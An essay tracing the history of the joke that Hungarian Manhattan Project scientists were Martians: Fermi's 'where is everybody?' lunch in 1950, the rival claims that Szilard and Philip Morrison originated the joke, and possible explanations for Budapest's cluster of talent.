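# "They Are Here and They Call Themselves Hungarians": The Martian Joke as an Answer to Fermi

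## What does the joke say, and what question does it answer?

Physicists in mid-twentieth-century America joked that a handful of their Hungarian colleagues came from another planet. These scientists were from Budapest, and most of them worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The best-known version of the joke answers a question from Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the building of the first nuclear reactor. Fermi asked why, if intelligent life is common in the universe, none of it has turned up on Earth. The answer is "They are here and they call themselves Hungarians", and most people who repeat it credit it to the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard.

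The Budapest physicist George Marx did more than anyone to spread this form. In *The myth of the martians and the golden age of Hungarian science*, Marx (1996) has Fermi start from the myriads of stars in the universe, many of them like the Sun and many of these probably with planets. A fair fraction of the planets will have liquid water and an atmosphere. Starlight will drive the synthesis of organic compounds, turning the ocean into a thin, warm soup in which something that copies itself will form. Natural selection will eventually produce thinking creatures with science and technology, who will travel to neighbouring planets, then to nearby stars, and finally all over the Galaxy. Such talented people could hardly overlook a place as beautiful as the Earth, so they should have arrived by now. Fermi asks, "so where are they?" and Szilard replies, "They are among us, but they call themselves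 Hungarians."

Szilard grants Fermi every step of the reasoning and disputes only the plain fact at the end of it, that nobody has come.

In *The Martians' Vision of the Future*, Marx credits the speech to the first page of *Life Itself*, by Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA. Crick had no part in the bomb project, so the familiar text is not a firsthand account.

### The lunch at Fuller Lodge

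Fermi did ask the question, or something very close to it. Eric Jones, a scientist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the bomb, investigated the story in 1984 while editing a book on interstellar migration. He complained in his letters that the anecdote was "slipping too rapidly into legend". The physicist Hans Mark remembered hearing it retold at Los Alamos in the early 1950s. Fermi had died in 1954, but three people who had eaten lunch with him that day were still alive: Emil Konopinski, Herbert York and Edward Teller, who was Hungarian. Their letters make up most of Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* (1985).

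The conversation began as the men walked to Fuller Lodge to eat. The others were discussing flying saucers when Konopinski joined them, and this reminded him of a cartoon in *The New Yorker*. Public trash cans had been vanishing from the streets of New York, and the cartoonist explained this by drawing little green men carrying the cans towards a flying saucer. Fermi called this a very reasonable theory because it accounted for two separate phenomena, the saucer reports and the missing cans. They went on to argue about whether a saucer could travel faster than light. Teller remembered Fermi asking him how likely it was that there would be clear evidence within ten years of a material object doing so. Teller said one in a million, and Fermi said ten percent. Teller was not certain, though, that Fermi asked the famous question on the same day.

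By the time they were at the table, the conversation had moved on. Fermi then asked, as Konopinski remembered it, "But where is everybody?" Teller remembered it as "Where is everybody?" and York as "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?" Konopinski and Teller both remembered laughter, which Teller attributed to the odd fact that everyone understood at once that Fermi meant extraterrestrials.

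Teller, York and Konopinski were recalling a lunch of more than thirty years before, and their accounts were not independent. Jones's letters of inquiry already contained the words "where is everybody?", and he sent Teller's answer to York and both answers to Konopinski. Their agreement on the wording is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Still, they did not accept everything Jones suggested. When he offered Teller the version then in circulation, in which Fermi looks up from a calculation and says "If you are right, then where is everybody?", Teller told him flatly that it was wrong, since Fermi had not tied the question to anything under discussion. Teller also thought that about eight people sat down to lunch, while Konopinski and York were sure there were four.

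Only York remembered any arithmetic. He wrote that after asking the question, Fermi estimated the probability of earthlike planets, of life given an earth, and of humans given life, as well as the likely rise and duration of high technology. From these figures Fermi concluded that visitors ought to have come "long ago and many times over". Jones pointed out that the same argument became familiar a decade later as the Drake equation, which multiplies factors of this kind to estimate how many civilizations in the Galaxy could be signalling to us. The argument is also close to Fermi's speech in the joke, except that there the question comes at the end, to set up the punch line.

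None of the three letters mentions a reply about Hungarians. Jones had not asked about one, so its absence is only weak evidence that nobody made it, though Teller would have had some reason to remember it. He thought that not much came of the conversation, except perhaps a remark that other living beings may be very far away and that we live "somewhere in the sticks" of the Galaxy.

The date of the lunch had to be worked out from recollections and a cartoon, because the laboratory's attendance and travel records no longer existed. Teller placed it soon after the war, probably before 1950. York suggested the summer of 1950, 1951 or 1952 and thought 1951 most likely, but he also linked the lunch to a visit he had made to prepare for a nuclear test called George. That test took place in May 1951, so a summer visit to prepare for it points to 1950. The best clue was the cartoon, by Alan Dunn,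 which Jones traced to the issue of 20 May 1950. Konopinski, who had described it from memory, confirmed that it was the one. He wrote that he was now certain of the summer of 1950, because the drawing had still been fresh in his mind at the time. In an inventory of Dunn's work, Syracuse University Libraries credit the cartoon with leading Fermi to his question. The letters don't support this, since the cartoon came up on the walk and both Teller and York remembered the question as coming out of nowhere.

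Fermi never published anything on the subject. The argument that now carries his name is largely Michael Hart's. In 1975, Hart reasoned that any advanced civilization would have colonized the Galaxy, and concluded that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". The phrase "Fermi's paradox" appeared in print in 1977, and "the Fermi paradox" is now the usual name for the conflict between arguments that aliens should have reached or signalled to us and the lack of any sign of them.

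Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects that Fermi doubted the feasibility of interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. He relies mainly on York, who recalled Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to manage it. York added that he was hazy about these remarks and that Jones should probably discount them, but Gray omits this warning. Gray's claim that Fermi did not doubt the existence of aliens is better supported, since none of the three remembered him questioning it. Milan Ćirković, in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), replies that misnaming a problem does not make it less real.

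The joke's Fermi assumes that travellers would fill the Galaxy, so he reasons like Hart. His question, "Where are they?", also doesn't match what any of the three survivors remembered. Gray traces that wording to writers who were not at the lunch, beginning with the astronomer Carl Sagan in 1963.

### The Martians and where they worked

The Hungarians of the joke, often called "the Martians", are usually five men from Budapest whose lives Hargittai tells together in *The Martians of Science* (2006). The dates below come from Bernstein's *The Great Escape* (2007), a review of that book and another on the same circle. Most of the achievements come from the CERN Courier's notice of the paperback, also titled *The Martians of Science*.

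| | Lived | Main work | Wartime base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore von Kármán | 1881–1963 | Aerodynamics; founded the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and helped establish the modern US Air Force | California, outside the Manhattan Project |
| Leo Szilard | 1898–1964 | Patented the nuclear chain reaction; set the Manhattan Project in motion through a letter that Einstein signed | Chicago |
| Eugene Wigner | 1902–1995 | Theoretical physics; design of the first large reactors | Chicago |
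| John von Neumann | 1903–1957 | Mathematics; the principle of modern computer architecture | Princeton, with visits to Los Alamos |
| Edward Teller | 1908–2003 | Thermonuclear weapons | Los Alamos |

People tend to set the joke at Los Alamos, but of the five only Teller was based there during the war. According to a book review published by the Mathematical Association of America, he read Arthur Koestler's *Darkness at Noon* at the laboratory in 1943. Von Neumann came and went. He was a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton when he joined the project in 1943, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John von Neumann*, and the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes him as a visitor to Los Alamos late that year. The laboratory was then struggling with implosion, in which explosives squeeze a small mass of nuclear material from all sides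 until it detonates. Von Neumann suggested driving the material inwards much faster to make the squeeze more even. The Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton, Einstein, and the Bomb* lists him and Teller among the researchers who gathered at Los Alamos, but it also lists Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, so being listed doesn't show that von Neumann was based there.

Wigner belonged to that Chicago laboratory, known as the Met Lab. In *Eugene Wigner, Nuclear Engineer*, Weinberg (2002) recalls first meeting him in the winter of 1942, when Wigner was commuting from Princeton. Wigner supervised the Met Lab's theoretical physics and reactor engineering until 1945 and led the group that designed the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, in Washington state.

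Szilard's whereabouts matter most, because he delivers the punch line. He moved to Chicago with Fermi early in 1942 and, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, stayed at the Met Lab for the rest of the war. John Manley, a physicist who left Chicago for Los Alamos in 1943, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Manley's Interview (1965)* that he had very little contact with Szilard after that. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, is unlikely to have wanted Szilard at its most secret site. Wellerstein (2015), in *The plot against Leo Szilard*, reproduces a letter that Groves drafted in October 1942 but never sent, asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard for the duration of the war. Groves had agents follow him instead.

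In July 1945 Szilard wanted scientists at Los Alamos to sign his petition against using the bomb on Japan, and a colleague, Ralph Lapp, took it there for him, as Szilard's biographer William Lanouette explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014). Philip Morrison, a physicist who was at Los Alamos and who said he had invented the Martian story himself, did not know whether Szilard ever went there, but in *Hungarians as Martians* he allows that Szilard may have come after the war. By 1950, however, Szilard had moved into biology at the University of Chicago, and he was not one of the four men whom Konopinski and York remembered at the table. If he ever gave Fermi that answer, he most likely gave it somewhere other than Los Alamos. The two had worked together for years, first at Columbia University in New York and then in Chicago, where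 Lanouette sets the exchange.

### The Martian story and the Hungarian reply

The joke depended on what colleagues noticed every day. These men had strong accents, and among themselves they spoke a language unrelated to those of Hungary's neighbours, which hardly anyone else on the secret project could follow. Teller recalled that von Neumann and Wigner's frequent telephone calls in Hungarian annoyed Groves. Marx also repeats a story, which he labels a myth, that when Groves once left a top-secret meeting for the men's room, Szilard suggested that they could now continue in Hungarian. The word "alien" probably helped too, since in American law it means any foreigner. Groves's unsent letter called Szilard an "enemy alien".

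Their intelligence also stood out, especially von Neumann's. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wondered, not altogether seriously, whether a brain like von Neumann's pointed to a species superior to man. People at Princeton said that he was a demigod who had studied human beings thoroughly and could imitate them perfectly. The Princeton story contains most of the Martian joke but doesn't mention Mars. Fermi held a similar opinion of the whole group, if the physicist Valentine Telegdi remembered him correctly: the Hungarians he had met were intelligent or terribly intelligent, and "mostly too intelligent".

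Two separate jokes grew out of this material. In the first, the Martian story, the Hungarians descend from Martians who landed in Europe long ago and have been hiding there ever since. The journalist John McPhee printed it in 1973 as a theory "long popular" among the Los Alamos theorists, in a passage that the SETI League's *Hungarians and the Fermi Paradox* quotes at length. The story works without Fermi's question, and McPhee's passage includes neither the question nor any answer to it. The second joke, the Hungarian reply, is the single line that Szilard speaks in Marx's version. It makes no sense without Fermi's question, which is about visitors from the stars, and it does not mention Mars.

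Retellers often combine the Martian story with Szilard's reply to Fermi. Lanouette, for example, says that the nickname "Martians" grew out of that reply. But a person can know the story without having heard the reply, and evidence for the age or authorship of one is not evidence for the age or authorship of the other. In his letter, Morrison recalled telling the Martian story at Los Alamos in 1945 or 1946, at least four years before the lunch at Fuller Lodge. Even if he was right on every point, his account would not establish whether Szilard ever answered Fermi.

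## Who first told it, and when?

Morrison is the only person known to have claimed he invented any part of the joke, and he claimed the Martian story. No known account of Szilard giving the Hungarian reply comes from anyone who heard him, so the case for Szilard depends on people who wrote the exchange down decades later.

### The case for Szilard

The oldest version of the reply that Marx cites is Crick's, in *Life Itself*. The National Library of Medicine dates the book to 1981 and describes it as speculation that an alien civilization deliberately seeded the Earth with microscopic organisms, so Fermi's question was a natural place for Crick to start. Crick had not been present at the exchange, and by 1981 Fermi had been dead for twenty-seven years and Szilard for seventeen. In the passage as Marx gives it, Crick gives no date or place for the exchange and does not say who told him about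 it.

Marx was not a witness either. According to Hargittai, he began writing extensively about the Martians in the 1980s. In the abstract of his 1996 article, Marx tells the whole exchange without mentioning Crick. He calls it "Francis Crick's version of the myth" only in the later essay, which is essentially a chapter from the 1997 edition of his book *The Voice of the Martians*. Crick and Marx are therefore a single source for the exchange. Other writers have since taken the story from Marx alone. 3 Seas Europe's *These Hungarian Scientists Were Nicknamed the Martians*, by the journalist Przemysław Bociąga, quotes Szilard's reply from Marx's book and leaves Crick out.

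*Europhysics News* printed a talk about Szilard's wit to mark the interment of his remains in Budapest in February 1998, a hundred years after his birth. Weaire wrote the introduction, in *Prescience and Conscience*. The talk appears to be Lanouette's, since he told the story in much the same way in 2014. In it, Fermi is leading a brainstorming session of Manhattan Project scientists at the University of Chicago. He thinks it likely that extraterrestrials "should have arrived here by now" and asks, "so where are they?" Szilard declares that they are among us, "but they call themselves Hungarians".

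Marx's 1996 abstract contains all of these phrases, word for word. Two people remembering a conversation separately would be very unlikely to match so exactly. The speaker almost certainly took the dialogue from Crick, either directly or through Marx, which leaves Chicago as the only new information.

Lanouette may have had a good reason for setting the story in Chicago. He wrote his biography of Szilard with the help of Szilard's brother Bela, so he could draw on memories that Crick and Marx did not have. But he gives no source for the setting, either in the talk or in the interview that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History published. By the time of the interview, the wording had also changed to "They're here, but they're called Hungarians", and partway through the story he starts calling the brainstorming session a seminar.

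The reply is in character for Szilard. At Rockefeller University in the 1950s, during a discussion with the mathematician Norbert Wiener about the origins of life, someone asked whether man would emerge on another planet like the Earth. Szilard said no, because "God wouldn't make the same mistake twice". The chemist Leslie Orgel, a colleague at the Salk Institute in California, remembered how much Szilard loved jokes. Orgel and Crick had worked out the idea behind *Life Itself* together, so Orgel could have passed the story on, but there is no evidence that he did. The Szilard joke he remembered best was about the philosopher Diogenes, who wanders through Athens, Rome and Paris with his lamp, looking for an honest man, and by the time he reaches Budapest is looking for his lamp.

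A reputation for wit also leads people to credit a man with jokes he never made. William Sears, an aerodynamicist who had been von Kármán's student and close friend, complained in *Von Kármán* (Sears, 1986) that people were already telling hundred-year-old absent-minded-professor stories about his late friend. He also disputed a claim in the memoirs of Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos, that von Kármán held one of the oldest pilot's licences in Europe. Sears wrote that von Kármán never flew an aeroplane.

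### Morrison's claim

On 13 January 1998, Morrison wrote privately to a friend at the SETI League, an organization that supports the search for signals from other civilizations. He wanted to correct a column in the winter 1998 issue of the League's newsletter, which had printed the exchange between Fermi and Szilard. He asked the League to keep the letter in its archives and not to publish it as a rejoinder. The League posted it in August 2005, after his death.

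He wrote that he made up the Martian story and told it widely at Los Alamos "in 1945 or maybe 46", first "probably" to Ulam. Unlike Crick, Marx and Lanouette, he was working there at the time he gives for the joke. He also had little to gain from the claim, since he did not want anyone to print the letter and wrote that there was "nothing important about the credit". But he was recalling something from more than fifty years earlier, and he was unsure of both the year and the first listener.

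The best support for him is Sears's article, which appeared twelve years before the letter. Sears credits the theory to "my friend Philip Morrison", who he says reached his conclusion "while working with Teller at Los Alamos". He describes introducing Morrison to von Kármán at the Statler Club in Ithaca, New York, and saying that Morrison had made a discovery about the Hungarians. Morrison then presented his evidence and conclusion. Von Kármán walked back and forth, chuckling and saying "Funniest thing I've heard!", then told Sears, "Mind you, I do not deny!"

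Morrison tells the same anecdote in his letter and shortens the answer to "I do not deny". He places the meeting "some years postwar". Sears gives no date, but the meeting must have happened before von Kármán died in 1963.

Sears was in the room when Morrison presented the Martian story as his own, at least thirty-four years before Morrison wrote the letter. It is therefore very unlikely that Morrison came to believe he had invented the story only in old age. Sears's account doesn't prove that Morrison did invent it, because Sears was not describing anything he had seen at Los Alamos and presumably learned about the story's origin from Morrison. Von Kármán's amusement is some further evidence, since it suggests that a leading member of the group had not heard the joke before, though he may just have been an appreciative listener.

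Sears acknowledged that his memory was imperfect, joking that there must be a "statute of limitations" after which a man may tell things the way he remembers them. He also believed that the five Martians had all gone to the same high school, whereas Hargittai counts three. But a mistake about schools in Budapest, which he knew of only at second hand, is little reason to doubt his memory of a meeting he had arranged himself. Morrison's letter also refers to Sears's 1994 autobiography, but that would not independently confirm his account.

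Morrison calls Szilard's exchange with Fermi "simply a folk tale" and says he knows this because he originated the theory of the Hungarians' Martian origin. But Szilard's reply is a separate joke, so originating the theory doesn't show that the exchange never happened.

Morrison answered Szilard's reply and McPhee's account of the Martian story as if they were one joke. The mistake is easy to understand, because the version of the column that The SETI League keeps online gives Szilard's reply first and then McPhee's account as its "cultural and historical basis". Morrison's disbelief still deserves some weight, since he had worked at the Chicago laboratory before moving to Los Alamos and might have heard about a celebrated reply to Fermi there. He does not say that he had asked anyone about it.

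### Los Alamos folklore and Fritz Houtermans

McPhee's account is the earliest of these in print, and it is compatible with Morrison's claim but does not confirm it. In *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1973), he attributes the story to the laboratory's Theoretical Division as a whole and names no inventor. He had not been there, as Morrison pointed out with some irritation. The passage goes on to Teller's impatience with work on the hydrogen bomb, which suggests that McPhee had in mind the years around 1950. If Morrison told the story widely in 1945 or 1946, it could easily have been in general circulation by then, but the same would be true if another theorist had started it.

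There is one small sign that Morrison had his own version of the joke. In 1998 he objected that McPhee had given the Martians the wrong motive for hiding, because in Morrison's version they were spies preparing an invasion. This agrees with a 1986 article by his friend Sears, which described a colony that "infiltrated" Buda and Morrison blowing its cover. Morrison knew the article, so his account is not fully independent of it.

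Later writers did not settle the matter. The American magazine *Yankee* printed a version in March 1980 that Marx quotes at length. It says that the scientists at Los Alamos accepted the theory, but does not credit any one of them with thinking of it. Hargittai's 2006 book says only that "someone suggested" that the Hungarians had come from Mars. He was unusually well placed to find out who. He had visited Teller in 1996 and interviewed Marx in 1999 and Crick in 2004, and he thanks Lanouette for his help. But he conducted most of his interviews for other purposes, and he may never have asked about the joke. He adds that nobody had ever questioned the story's trustworthiness, but Morrison had questioned at least the part about Szilard, in the letter that the League posted the year before the book came out.

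A rival candidate is the physicist Fritz Houtermans, who knew several of the Hungarians in the 1930s. Bociąga quotes him as saying that "they were really visitors from Mars". *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World" (an Abridged Version)* (2015), which is about Houtermans, calls it a "legend" that he named seven Hungarian scientists "Martians" because nobody in the West could understand their language. The seven are the usual five plus the chemists George de Hevesy and Michael Polanyi. The introduction rejects the legend and instead credits Szilard with jokingly suggesting that Hungary was a front for aliens from Mars.

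Neither piece traces the quip to anyone who heard Houtermans make it. The usual candidate for a firsthand source is physicist Otto Frisch's 1979 memoir, but the date of the remark matters more than the date of the book. If Houtermans was already calling the Hungarians Martians in the 1930s, Morrison was not the first to have the idea, though he could have had it independently. Bociąga says only that Houtermans made the remark "later". Without a date, the quip is a reason for caution about calling Morrison the first, but it does not show that someone else preceded him.

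### The order in print

Set out by date of publication, the main written versions look like this:

| Published | Writer | Which joke | Where and when the writer sets it | Was the writer there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | McPhee | Martian story | Los Alamos, no year | No |
| 1980 | *Yankee* magazine | Martian story | Los Alamos, no year | Unknown |
| 1981 | Crick | Hungarian reply | No place or year | No |
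| 1986 | Sears | Martian story | Los Alamos, while Morrison worked with Teller | Only when Morrison told it to von Kármán |
| 1996–1997 | Marx | Both | Los Alamos for the Martian story | No |
| 1998 | Lanouette | Both | Chicago, during the Manhattan Project, for the reply | No |
| 2005, written in 1998 | Morrison | Martian story | Los Alamos, 1945 or 1946 | Yes |

The Martian story appeared in print eight years before the Hungarian reply, and McPhee described it as already old. No source in the table includes both jokes until the 1990s. Lanouette states that the nickname "Martians" grew out of Szilard's reply, but the earlier writers who explain why Hungarians are Martians don't mention Fermi. This evidence counts against his claim but doesn't refute it, since people can tell a joke for decades before anyone prints it.

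The reply is also missing from the popular version of the story that Jones described to the three lunch companions when he wrote to them in 1984, although Crick's book had been out for three years. That version ends with the question and doesn't mention Szilard. Jones either had not come across the reply or did not think it worth asking about. Either way, it does not seem to have been a fixed part of the story among the scientists he was talking to.

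### Could Szilard still have said it?

If the exchange took place in Chicago during the war, Fermi was asking his question at least five years before the lunch in 1950. That is possible, since people repeat good questions, and according to a legend that Jones found in earlier books, Fermi asked this one at Los Alamos during the war or shortly afterwards. But Carl Sagan, who had helped spread that legend, could no longer remember where he had heard it. None of the three survivors described the question as a favourite of Fermi's, and it had surprised Teller and York.

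The exchange would fit more easily in the early 1950s. Fermi and Szilard were both at the University of Chicago after the war, and Fermi only visited Los Alamos in the summers. He could have brought the question home in 1950 and asked Szilard at any time before his own death in 1954. The three men at the lunch would then have had no reply to remember. But no source gives this date, and Lanouette places the exchange during the Manhattan Project.

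Jones had not asked the three about Szilard's response, but a SETI League columnist asked one of them, Teller, about it late in his life, after Teller had reminisced about Fermi's question. According to the column, Teller answered "quite vehemently": "No! We're Martians!" He was correcting the punch line, and he neither denied nor confirmed that Szilard had said it.

Morrison and Szilard could both have contributed. If Morrison's dates are right, the Martian story was going around Los Alamos by 1946, and Szilard had plenty of friends there who could have told it to him. He would then only have had to adapt it to answer Fermi's question. According to the 1998 talk, Szilard once told the writer Max Lerner that Martians had come to Earth in a spaceship and left behind only their stupidest members, Hungarians like himself, Wigner and von Neumann. The talk gives no date for that conversation,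 so it is unclear from this account whether Szilard got the idea from Morrison's story or was telling Martian jokes before Morrison was.

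## How do the versions differ, and are their three proofs true?

The tellers of the Martian story all agree that the Hungarians are Martians, but they disagree about what the Martians are doing on Earth. In McPhee's version, which The SETI League quotes, they are hiding. They left Mars "several aeons ago" and landed in what is now Hungary, among tribes who would have hacked them to pieces for being different. They mostly passed as human but could not hide three traits: their wanderlust, which came out in "the Hungarian gypsy"; their language, which was unrelated to any in the surrounding countries; and their unearthly intelligence. As evidence, McPhee named Teller, Wigner, Szilard and von Neumann.

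*Yankee* magazine kept the three traits in 1980 and called them "three firm proofs". In the text that Marx reproduces, the Martians' spaceship crash-landed in the middle of Europe well over a thousand years ago, so they did not choose Hungary. That date is much closer to real history than McPhee's aeons, since the Hungarians' ancestors arrived about then and the country celebrated its millennium in 1896. The magazine also added three Budapest-born scientists to McPhee's four: von Kármán, Dennis Gabor, who invented holography, and John Kemeny, who helped create the programming language BASIC.

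Morrison thought it made no sense for the Martians to be hiding. He asked why anyone would leave an advanced planet for the Danube, and why Martians would be afraid of barbarians. In his version they are spies. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies had learned a great deal about Europe and put covert support in place. Morrison reasoned that invading a whole planet would need far more preparation, perhaps a millennium or two, with a safe base, a large staff and a nation whose strange language would serve as cover, whereas in McPhee's version the language gives the Martians away.

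The spies' interest in nuclear weapons was part of the plan. Szilard began proposing an atomic bomb a few years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of the nucleus that makes one possible. The Martians had better weapons and did not need the bomb. They meant it as bait, because the threat of a long nuclear war would divide humanity and make it easier to conquer. Morrison wrote that they carried out this plan and that it "almost worked."

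Some of this probably dates from after 1945. Morrison called the story a "long-elaborated spoof", and the long nuclear war sounds more like the 1950s, as does his appeal to the beauty of the Gabor sisters, Hungarian actresses whose American fame came mostly in that decade. The invasion plot also circulated without being attributed to him. Leon Lederman, a former director of the particle physics laboratory Fermilab, wrote in 1993 that many "otherwise calm observers" believed Martians had settled Budapest to take over the Earth.

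In the version Szilard told Max Lerner, which comes from the talk that Weaire introduced, the expedition has already gone home and left behind its stupidest members, the Hungarians. This version is modest about the Hungarians, since it implies that the other Martians were far more intelligent.

The version credited to Houtermans drops Hungarian ancestry altogether. It appears in the blurb of Marx's book *The Voice of the Martians*, which the Hungarian bookseller Antikvarium.hu reproduces. In it, the scientists who worked on nuclear power were visitors from Mars who could not speak English without an alien accent. To avoid discovery, they pretended to be Hungarians, who are well known for having a foreign accent in every language but their own. Houtermans adds that this would be hard to check, "because Hungary is so far away".

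The blurb gives no source for the quotation. This wording can hardly date from before August 1945, when the public first learned of the atomic bomb, though he could have made a shorter remark earlier. He was a likely source for such a joke. According to the *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World"*, he was good at inventing funny nicknames, and a colleague filled a forty-page book with his anecdotes.

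Alexander (2017), in *The Atomic Bomb Considered As Hungarian High School Science Fair Project*, gives another version, in which Martian scouts landed in Budapest in the late nineteenth century, stayed for about a generation, decided that the planet was unsuitable and left. The scientists were their children with local women. Alexander attributes this version to physicists on the Manhattan Project, but it looks like a later reworking, because McPhee, *Yankee* and Morrison all have the Martians in Hungary for a thousand years or more. It explains better than the older story why the scientists came from one city and one generation, since Martians who landed a millennium ago should have produced geniuses in every century. 3 Seas Europe puts the landing at around 1900, which is too late to account for von Kármán, who was already about nineteen.

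### How the scientists took up the label

Marx writes that von Kármán, von Neumann and Szilard all enjoyed the myth. Teller was especially pleased that his initials were E.T., and complained of a leak: "Von Kármán must have been talking." He answered the SETI League columnist in the same spirit: "No! We're Martians!" Bernstein writes that people were calling the five men Martians by about the late 1940s and that von Kármán may have been the first to do so. That is hard to reconcile with Sears's account, in which von Kármán seems to be hearing the theory for the first time from Morrison.

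The label could also be a burden. Telegdi, who was younger than the five, said in a 1989 talk in Budapest that a young Hungarian abroad might do well to hide where he came from, because otherwise people would take him for one of the Martians and expect too much of him.

Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, recalled a joke that two intelligent species live on Earth, humans and Hungarians. Like the Princeton story about von Neumann the demigod, it made the same point without Mars. Marx offered what he called the only factual evidence of Martian descent, a crater on Mars named after von Kármán. He also listed craters on the Moon named after von Kármán, Szilard (122 kilometres across) and von Neumann, and an asteroid named after Teller.

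### Wanderlust and language

McPhee and *Yankee* both base the argument from wanderlust on the "gypsies", but the Roma did not originate in Hungary. Morrison called them "a false note" in the story. He wrote that they were refugees from Rajasthan, in north-western India, who had reached Romania before Hungary and had spread as far west as Spain and Britain. He was a physicist writing from general knowledge, and the exact region is less certain than he made it sound. But linguists class Romani with the Indo-Aryan languages of northern India, so he was right about the Roma's Indian origin.

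The scientists moved from Budapest to Germany and then to the United States, but they had little choice. Szilard comes closest to a natural wanderer. He lived mostly in hotels and kept a suitcase packed, though 3 Seas Europe traces the packed suitcase to his narrow escape from Nazi Germany.

The claim about the language is half true. Hungarian is unrelated to the languages of the surrounding countries, which are nearly all Indo-European. But it is related to other languages on Earth, including Finnish and Estonian, which also belong to the Uralic family. Its closest relatives are Khanty and Mansi, the languages of small communities in western Siberia. *Yankee* went further than McPhee, claiming that Hungarian has "not the slightest connection" with the neighbours' languages. That is wrong, because Hungarian has borrowed many words from them.

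Hungarian has some features that are unusual in Europe. For example, it puts the family name first, like Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Marx says that when Telegdi wanted to learn Japanese, he went to Budapest for a textbook written in Hungarian because he found the two grammars similar. Such similarities may help a student, but they do not show that two languages are related.

Kemeny half-seriously linked the language to the intelligence, saying that Hungarian children learn to read and write so easily that they have more time left for mathematics. Hungarian spelling is fairly regular, but so is Finnish spelling, and children all over Hungary learned the same rules without developing von Neumann's mathematical ability.

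These men also grew up with languages other than Hungarian. Wigner's family spoke Hungarian and German, and a governess taught him French. The von Neumann children had German and French governesses. Von Kármán may be the best case for a special link between Hungarian and mathematics. According to Hargittai, he could add and subtract in several languages as an adult but could multiply only in Hungarian.

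### Why so many from Budapest?

Of the three proofs, only intelligence still needs explaining. The CERN Courier points out that all five came from well-to-do Jewish families who lived within walking distance of one another. Ulam, quoted in the same blurb as Houtermans, said Budapest produced an exceptional amount of scientific talent in the two decades around the First World War, and left historians of science to explain why.

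Chance may have played some part. Webb (2015), in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens . . . Where Is Everybody?*, judges such a group "rare, but probably not unique". He compares it to the Bronx High School of Science in New York, where Sheldon Glashow and Steven Weinberg, who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in physics, were in the same class. Gerald Feinberg, who developed the idea of the tachyon, a hypothetical faster-than-light particle, was in that class too. Webb concludes that "coincidences happen", noting also that Hitler, Stalin, Trotsky, Tito and Freud all lived within a couple of miles of each other in Vienna in 1913.

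The Vienna example shows why we shouldn't pick out famous people afterwards and marvel at how close together they lived. The Bronx school admits pupils by examination and specializes in science, so its example shows instead that a cluster of physicists can have ordinary causes, and Budapest had several possible ones.

None of the versions mentions that the Martians were Jewish. Alexander says he first collected all the interesting Hungarians he could find and only then discovered that every one was of Jewish descent (reposted on the blog Isegoria as *The atomic bomb was basically a Hungarian high school science fair project*). Historians of the group therefore usually begin in 1867, when Hungary gave Jews equal civil and legal rights. The new freedom attracted immigrants, and Hargittai ranks Budapest among the world's main destinations for Jewish migrants, perhaps second only to New York.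 By the First World War, about a fifth of the city's nearly one million people were Jewish.

Equal rights did not open every career to Jews, because the Hungarian nobility kept the civil service and the army largely to itself. It left the professions to others, and Marx says that by about 1900 more than half of the country's lawyers and doctors had Jewish roots. He exaggerates when he says that no political career was open to Jews, since Hargittai cites a count of sixteen Jewish members in a parliament of 413. But the pattern fits the Martians' fathers well. Szilard's father had a company that built bridges and railways, Wigner's was a director of a leather factory, and Teller's was a lawyer. Historians disagree about whether these opportunities came from Hungarian liberalism or from a backward, almost feudal society whose gentry looked down on business.

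Budapest was also growing faster than any other major European city. It opened the first underground railway on the Continent and had a telephone news service before there was radio. Parents expected their children to do better than they had. This helps explain why the city produced many educated people, but hundreds of thousands of others lived there too. The explanation may lie outside Budapest, since Szilard's ancestors came from Galicia, a region now divided between Poland and Ukraine, and von Neumann's probably did too. Hargittai says nobody has yet compiled a list of the famous scientists whose families came from there. If the list were long, the Hungarians would be part of a larger group.

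The most popular explanation is a remarkable school. Alexander says von Neumann, Wigner and "possibly Teller" attended the same Budapest high school at about the same time, and Sears thought all five went to one school. Hargittai corrects both, explaining that von Neumann and Wigner attended the Lutheran Gimnázium, a year apart, but Teller went to the Minta, or "model", school, as von Kármán had a generation earlier. Szilard went to a less well-known school near his home that emphasized the sciences.

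The teaching was sometimes superb. At the Lutheran school, László Rátz lent Wigner advanced mathematics books and arranged for university professors to tutor von Neumann. Wigner later kept a photograph of Rátz in his office at Princeton. The physics teacher, Sándor Mikola, taught Wigner so much that his first university physics courses taught him nothing new. But Mikola was dismissive of atomic theory, and he was annoyed when Wigner gave a talk on relativity.

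Szilard called his mathematics teacher "a complete idiot" and studied the subject with two friends instead. Von Kármán loved the Minta school, which taught mathematics through practical examples and let pupils work out the rules for themselves, but his father had inspired it, so he was not impartial. Teller was miserable there. When he found a simpler solution than the one on the blackboard, his teacher called him a genius and added that he didn't like geniuses. Teller later said this teacher had set him back several years.

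Good schools cannot be the whole answer, because one of the five learned his mathematics outside class and another thought his school had held him back. Hargittai concludes that schooling was not decisive, though he calls it the most important influence on them in Hungary outside their families. The families' influence began early. At six, von Kármán could multiply six-digit numbers in his head. His father, afraid he would become a freak, asked him to stop thinking about mathematics. Nationwide competitions identified mathematical talent from many schools. Von Kármán won first place, and the others also did well, except Wigner, who thought it conceited to compete.

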